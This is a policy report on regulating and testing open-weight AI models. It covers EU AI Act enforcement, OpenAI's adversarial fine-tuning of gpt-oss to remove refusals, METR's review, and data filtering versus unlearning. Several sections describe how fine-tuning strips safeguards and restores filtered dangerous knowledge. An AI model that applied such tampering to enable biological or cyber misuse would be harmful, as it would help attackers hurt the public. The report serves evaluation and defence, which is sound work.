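The drafters made some allowance for open models. A company must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or deletes them, and need not protect them at all if a more capable open model is already available. As *Beyond the Binary* reports, the Code also acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of open weights. It emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

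The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had published open models or soon would. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land (2025) reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A voluntary code can contain more specific measures than the law behind it, and a company may reasonably fear that regulators will come to treat them as the minimum. But Meta's legal duties remained the same. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns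 that they may receive more requests for information. Companies that sign can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of the commitments they have carried out.

### Duties that assume control

Several of the systemic-risk duties are easier to meet for a hosted model than for a downloadable one. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The Commission interprets this as the period from the start of the main training run until people stop using the model. The developer of an open model can retest the published weights and warn users throughout that period, but it cannot change the copies users already have.

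Incident reporting under the Act has the same weakness as under California's SB 53, because the developer of an open model may never hear of an incident. But the Act allows companies that build products on a model to complain to the AI Office about its provider, and those companies may see failures that the developer cannot.

The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which run on the company's own servers. Recalling an open model would mean asking the developer to delete the model's download page. The guidelines treat the developer of an uploaded model as its provider, not the site that hosts it, so the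 Commission would need the hosts' cooperation or another law to remove copies from other websites.

The term "recall" is therefore easy to misunderstand in the same way as "full shutdown" was in California. The Commission does have power over a model's official distribution, and could use it to stop businesses from adopting a dangerous model if it acted within days. After millions of downloads, a recall order would mostly affect companies that obey the law.

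The duties that apply before release suit both open and closed models much better. A developer can notify the Commission, test for misuse and document the results whether it plans to sell access or publish the weights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply, and do not have to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent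 experts to support enforcement, and channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office expected developers to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed any representative they needed. The Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, contrasts these requests with the very cooperative supervision of the previous year.

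The enforcement steps made public that autumn concerned closed models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No public action against an open-model developer appears to have followed the first requests. This is consistent with *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026), which reported on the eve of enforcement that observers expected the office to begin with safety problems common to all providers.

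Limited staff may be another reason. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups asked for the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission, so the office could start by testing these models at relatively low cost, but it could not tell from the weights how much computing power the training had used.

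The 10^25 threshold has also been criticised as outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which was based on 2023 technology. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to new criteria for systemic risk. The Commission had made no commitment by April, and the threshold does not appear to have changed since.

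Raising the threshold would free open models from more duties than closed ones. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, models between the old and new thresholds would lose their systemic-risk duties. Closed models in that range would keep the four basic duties, but open models under a free licence would also regain their exemption from documentation, so the authorities would know least about the models that nobody can withdraw after release. The Commission could avoid this by designating the most capable open models individually, but it would then need the criteria it has postponed.

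### Developers outside the EU

Many of the strongest open models come from China, and European companies increasingly use them. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese article on the choices facing the models' developers, says that low prices and fear of losing access to American models have made Chinese models more attractive. Its example is Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software.

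The article reports that Chinese model developers were missing from the roughly 190 signatories of an EU code of practice. That code covers the labelling of AI-generated content and is separate from the one for general-purpose models, so their absence is weak evidence of how they assess dangerous capabilities. The article also wrongly states that the Act imposes the full systemic-risk duties on every advanced Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations only if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

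Huxiu describes a dilemma for Chinese companies deciding whether to sign EU codes. Signing could help them win European customers but might cause trouble under Chinese restrictions on exporting advanced weights. Staying out would raise their compliance costs in Europe and leave them without a say in the rules.

The exemption makes foreign developers harder to reach. A Chinese company with a qualifying model below the systemic-risk threshold needs no representative in the EU, so the AI Office has to deal with the company directly. The company must still publish a training summary and have a copyright policy, but a fine may be difficult to collect if it has no offices or customers in Europe. If the model is above the threshold, the company needs a representative, whom the AI Office can contact.

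A foreign developer can also keep its model off the EU market by clearly excluding distribution and use there. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to meet a provider's duties for a model it did not train, possibly without the records needed to write the training summary.

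## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing for misuse before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Outside reviewers commented on the method while OpenAI could still change it, and the researchers published their results.

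No law seems to have required this testing. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply three days before the release, but the strictest of them probably did not cover gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the training time for the larger model as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at about 40 per cent of their top speed, which is typical, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI probably did not have to document the model for the authorities either, because it used a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

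### What a test of the released model misses

Developers often check a new model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. The developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms this way, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's report on its experiments. The results describe the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it before using it.

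One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 per cent. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts. An official who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could not help a would-be attacker at all.

Testing with prompts alone also tends to understate danger. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors explain that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and propose that evaluators also alter the model's weights or internal activity. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards. Across models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, removing safeguards increased dangerous abilities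 more in larger models, so counting refusals is most misleading for the largest ones.

Tests of the unmodified model still help deployers, whose customers can't retrain it. OpenAI found that gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as its closed model o4-mini, but was worse at following a deployer's instructions when a user tried to override them. A deployer who knows this can add filters.

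### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI has an internal policy on severe risks, called the Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any category, so OpenAI asked two further questions:

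1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

The first question sets an absolute limit, and the second tests marginal risk against existing open models. OpenAI answered no to both and released the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right rule if different answers would have stopped the release. OpenAI did not commit that firmly. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision" and that the company also weighs threat models, safeguards and other evidence.

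The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. OpenAI's researchers played this role using the company's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they doubted that fine-tuning would change that.

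They also assumed that the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, since withholding gpt-oss would otherwise achieve little. This assumption depends more on the attacker lacking expertise than lacking money. Mowshowitz estimated that the computing to train gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

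### What the tests found

The researchers brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. The other results were more mixed. The table omits an expert score where OpenAI gave none or where the tests had no common score.

| Test | Expert score | Result for the retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, about level with the three open rivals |
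| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the measure | Between the two expert scores, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts, clearly above the open rivals |
| Four outside biology tests, run with SecureBio | – | On average level with o3, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
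| Professional-level hacking challenges | – | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | – | 0% without hints, like every other model |

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 only on hands-on knowledge, by one point. In the model card, o3 scored higher on that test. The researchers used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss for the paper and the release version for the card, so a difference of a point or two means little.

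Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were not specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

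### Was the added risk small?

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High and that the marginal risk of releasing it was small. The study's weaknesses affect these two claims differently.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same adversarial training because they lacked the capacity to do it for every model. This makes the finding of small marginal risk more convincing. An attacker could choose between the original and retrained versions of a rival, so retraining could only raise its worst-case score and narrow any lead gpt-oss had. But it also means nobody knew how dangerous the baseline was. If the same training would have improved DeepSeek's model in biology as much as it improved gpt-oss, the public already had access to more dangerous abilities than the published comparison showed.

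Weak training is a problem for the claim that gpt-oss was below High, because it makes the model look safer than it is. The researchers acknowledged that their training sets were small and their software tools simple. They had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone may find a better method years later and apply it to the same weights.

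The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open rival, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, finished its tests before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI then compared those two models with the retrained gpt-oss itself and found them competitive, which made its own release look less significant. Mowshowitz objected that such comparisons let risk build up over successive releases, and for the same reason Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

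The case that gpt-oss added little biological risk also depends on how one weighs the tests. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of rival open models even before adversarial training. Scientists based that test on procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers. Giving that test the most weight would show a larger advance than averaging all the tests.

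It is also unclear what a lead of 3 to 5 points means in practice. Most of the tests use harmless questions about steps that might hold an attacker back. They don't measure whether a novice with gpt-oss gets further in a laboratory than one without it, although OpenAI defines High in biology by the help a model gives to novices. The scores also leave out the cost of using a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end processor, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so some attackers might choose gpt-oss even if the two scored the same. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

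The study did not cover other harms, such as fraud and harassment. Mowshowitz was more worried that competitors, particularly in China, would train their own models on gpt-oss's output and close the gap with American companies. He thought the release was a mistake because of this risk, which tests for misuse by attackers don't measure.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little risk was strong in cybersecurity, where even retrained versions failed the hardest tasks, and weaker in biology. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt still saw about a 25 per cent chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but thought the release made the world safer on balance.

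### METR's review of the method

Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR later published its own account of the review:

1. OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and records of tests on an adversarially trained o4-mini.
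2. The reviewers put questions to the researchers at a meeting.
3. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as highly urgent.
4. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, then told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

METR's review was useful because METR saw the method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, when its advice could still change the experiments. A review of only the finished paper would have come too late to improve the results before the release.

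METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already passed the expert scores on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. As METR had recommended, OpenAI also gave gpt-oss more training in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, to bring the experiment closer to a worst case.

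OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations on eliciting dangerous abilities or adding tests. OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work would almost certainly have taken longer. The 17 recommendations are therefore not a full list of what METR might have wanted. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

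METR reported that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but its own table adds up to 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Reducing risk | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The model card doesn't resolve the difference, because it gives only combined figures for all the reviewers: OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

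### The unpublished thresholds

That request was the most important point left unresolved. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not tell METR what they were, why it chose them or how it registered them.

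On the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, an individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63 per cent, while the answers that experts most often choose score 80 per cent. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored between the two, so whether the models outperform experts depends on which baseline is used. The 54 per cent expert baseline for ProtocolQA is also ambiguous, because the paper describes it as the 80th-percentile score and the model card as the consensus score. Without the thresholds, readers can't tell which measure counted towards the decision, or how much.

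METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. It recognised that this is difficult when developers add new tests, and suggested they could instead show the current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Showing them in advance would let a reviewer confirm that a company had not changed the thresholds after seeing a model's scores.

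METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one substantial edit because METR's discussion of the criteria for High mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR removed the passage and said its conclusions had not changed.

The edit concerned METR's main remaining criticism, so readers can't see how OpenAI's explanation of its criteria developed, though nothing suggests that the draft contained anything damaging. OpenAI would probably not have shared its unpublished methods without some promise of confidentiality, and METR used that access to improve the tests. METR also disclosed the agreement and described the edit, so readers at least know that something is missing. A better agreement could protect training methods while letting reviewers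 discuss how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release.

### What an official could learn from the published record

A health ministry official who read the paper, the model card and METR's account in 2025 could safely have concluded that gpt-oss's refusals would not stop a skilled attacker. OpenAI had shown this itself, although the opposite result would have served its interests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) also listed gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. The case for releasing the model therefore rested on its limited abilities, and OpenAI's experiments did nothing to make the model harder to misuse.

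The official could also have concluded that, with the methods OpenAI tried, gpt-oss was no better at hacking than a closed model already on the market, and that other open models came close to it on most biology tests. But because OpenAI kept its threshold for High secret, nobody outside the company could have confirmed that the model was below it. METR's involvement was not an approval of the release. The scores could not show that a better-equipped attacker would also fail. METR's review also did not cover the case of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

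A government laboratory could repeat the experiments, but it would have to make its own retrained versions because OpenAI sensibly kept its versions private. Removing the refusals would be cheap, but reproducing the full worst case could cost millions of dollars. An official with a smaller budget could learn a good deal by asking OpenAI to disclose its thresholds in confidence.

### Tests of later open releases

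OpenAI hoped that other developers would use its study as a guide, but comparable tests are still rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that only one of 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026 met all four of their testing recommendations, and most met none. These totals don't show whether Meta, Google or Mistral ran worst-case tests on their 2026 models.

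Developers have little incentive to publish such tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may currently gain little from disclosing how they manage the risks of open models. A company that reports a worst-case test gives critics figures to dispute, and it may have to explain a bad result.

Voluntary practices can also lapse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss, consulting outsiders and reporting which recommendations it had rejected. But he said that OpenAI had once committed to equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, failed to carry them out, and then quietly dropped the commitment.

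Z.ai has endorsed worst-case testing more explicitly than any other Chinese developer. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, calls tests of adversarially fine-tuned models a "necessary step" before an open release and cites OpenAI's study as an example. The framework recommends full release only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had removed the model's safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm.

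Z.ai published the framework in November 2026, about three months after releasing GLM-5.3. It had announced that model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company had spent two extra weeks on safety assessment because of the model's cyber abilities. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a Concordia AI researcher said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Selected security partners tested the model before the weights came out.

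Z.ai was open about the model's abilities. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than two leading closed models. Officials could see clearly from these scores that the model's abilities had jumped. But the scores did not show how much more capable an attacker could make the model by retraining it, and the framework's account of the release mentions "safety evaluations" without saying whether Z.ai tested retrained versions.

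Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the weights do not have to use them. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service.

A developer that wanted to repeat OpenAI's method today would also need an absolute threshold for danger, and outsiders would need to know what it was. OpenAI could use o3 as a safe reference point because it had judged o3 to be below High. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a closed model, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. An open model could now score well below the best closed model and still be dangerous, so a developer could no longer answer OpenAI's first question by comparing the two.

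The timing of outside review also matters. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method before the company released gpt-oss. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after Z.ai released the weights.

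## Removing dangerous knowledge from models before release

Attackers can strip an open model of its refusals and filters, so a legislator might ask developers to release only models that lack dangerous knowledge. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on when the developer acts, because keeping knowledge out of a model is much easier than removing it later.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

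Suppose a model's training data includes papers on how a virus might become more infectious. The developer can train the finished model to decline questions about them, but the knowledge stays in the weights. This protection can be very weak. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model refused almost every direct request for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, but its refusals were easy to get around.

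The developer can also try to make a finished model forget an unwanted subject. "Machine unlearning" methods train the model further so that it gives poor answers on that subject. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the subject. But earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. More training on the subject can bring them back.

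A developer can also remove papers on a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch, which takes more data and work than uncovering knowledge already in the model.

Unlearning has a poor record. Researchers measure its resistance to reversal in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. In their survey, Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even the best unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of steps. Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attacked these defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, since 300 steps of 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. Methods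 that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most of the work cited in the survey dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer methods may do better.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when a model never learns dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, but filtered the text differently. They used harmless facts related to biological threats, such as those about viruses and laboratory techniques, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

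Their full filter had two stages:

1. A simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need another check and stayed in the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, examined the rest and removed those it judged too close to the unwanted subject.

The first stage would pass a recipe. It might flag an article on cattle disease, but the second stage should then clear it. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training.

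The second stage used 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model, and the first stage used only word searches, which need little computing power. The share should be even smaller for larger models. The work of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing power needed for training also rises with the size of the model, so a model ten times as large could use the same text without more filtering. Fixing a mistake can take much more computing power. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

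O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as with the unlearning methods they compared. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore remove an unlearning safeguard by accident, but it probably would not undo the effect of data filtering.

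These results come from researchers attacking their own defence, and outsiders have often broken defences that looked strong in their designers' tests. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more. They published the models, so anyone can test this.

They also point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it longer would have cost little. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used in the attack is part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. A filter might stop a hobbyist, but the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could probably afford to attempt this kind of attack.

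The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. To test knowledge of harmless biology, the researchers used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genomics, because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. That was sensible for the experiment, but it means the study can't show how much filtering would hurt vaccine researchers, who need some of the knowledge it removes.

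### What a filter cannot prevent

A model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, and the filtered models answered them well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so combining it with filtering works better than using either alone, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

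A model that explains a dangerous document may add little to what an attacker can do if the document is easy to find with an ordinary search. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. A model that knows no virology might choose the wrong papers or miss what is important in them. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. The answer matters for policy because many people now use models as agents that search for documents themselves.

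Filtering works better against some harms than others. It has worked for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training data. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing examples of abuse does not remove the ability to be abusive, because a model needs no special facts for it. A law that required filtering might therefore help guard against biological weapons but do little about harassment.

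Besides filtering the training data, the researchers added false information about biological threats to it. This did not clearly work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests about those threats. The researchers think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

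OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data too, reusing the filters for hazardous material that it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had its biology data halved. The two models performed about equally well on general tests. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology once they had trained both models to stop refusing, but it did not.

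This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the relevant text, and a fact that appears in 1,000 documents still appears in 500 after half are removed. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all the relevant text. gpt-oss-120b is also about 17 times as large as their models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

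The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured whether a model knew particular facts, while OpenAI's biology tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where strong general reasoning may make up for missing facts. Other differences in training between o4-mini and gpt-oss could also have hidden an effect of filtering. Outsiders can't easily find out which explanation is right, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

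Wallace and colleagues suggested that if twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skills that attackers and defenders share

Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as the company trained it further. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general training data and security-related practice tasks in the later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

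It then ran its own test, which gives a model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
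| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

CAISI had found K3 better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, so it was not a weak starting point. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Extra attempts could close the gap between the released model and the unfiltered one. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed about 42 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and would be more likely to succeed within five attempts than the unfiltered model was within three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, but an attacker working on a private copy of a program can usually try a few more times.

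The most likely reason for the small effect is that attack and defence draw on many of the same skills. To repair a memory error, a programmer has to read the code, work out which input triggers the error and run the program to confirm it. An attacker does the same before writing the attack. If a developer removed all of these skills, the model would be bad at fixing software, which is one of the main things customers want from it. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old systems that get little attention.

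Moonshot's comparison can't rule out two other explanations. Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant material. Its Kimi website also describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of training. Nobody outside a large company has shown how filtering from the start would affect the hacking skills of a model this size.

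The 81 per cent also leaves out whatever someone could add by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

In outside testing since then, the released model did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. The three simulated networks used had stronger defences than those in AISI's earlier tests. No open model had reached that level before, although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

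*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's result is consistent with that aim, because closed models had reached the same level months earlier. But this comparison measures marginal risk against closed models, whose operators can still step in against misuse. Among open models, V4.1-Flash was already slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. On AISI's longer attacks, however, K3.1 Pro gave people who run their own models a new ability.

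Legislators also have to deal with the overlap between attackers' and defenders' skills. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The restriction could also keep useful tools from defenders, who need to find flaws in order to repair them.

### What a rule could require

A regulator could write and check some requirements now, but others ask for something no developer can supply.

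| Requirement | Possible now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose which subjects the developer filtered, at what stages of training, and how much data it removed | Yes | The developer has the records, and officials could inspect them in confidence |
| Report test scores with and without the removal | Often | Moonshot did this, but a second full training run would be very expensive, so some comparisons would need smaller models |
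| Let outsiders try to restore the missing knowledge before release | Yes | Researchers already run such attacks, though results depend on their skill and budget |
| Test the model with relevant documents and web search | Yes | O'Brien and colleagues did the first part with 1,000 questions |
| Filter a defined area of biology out of new models | Partly | It is cheap, but the best evidence comes from small models |
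| Remove hacking skills but keep defensive ones | No | Casper and colleagues list this as an open question |
| Guarantee that nobody can undo a safeguard | No | Enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any known one |

A rule requiring models to resist tampering would need to specify the data, the computing budget and the kinds of attack used in the test. If it demanded only resistance for "10,000 steps" of training, a developer could easily satisfy it by testing with tiny batches or irrelevant text. The rule would also need to let testers adjust their settings, since a defence that holds at one setting may fail at another. Someone other than the developer should do the testing, because outsiders have often broken defences that their designers thought were strong.

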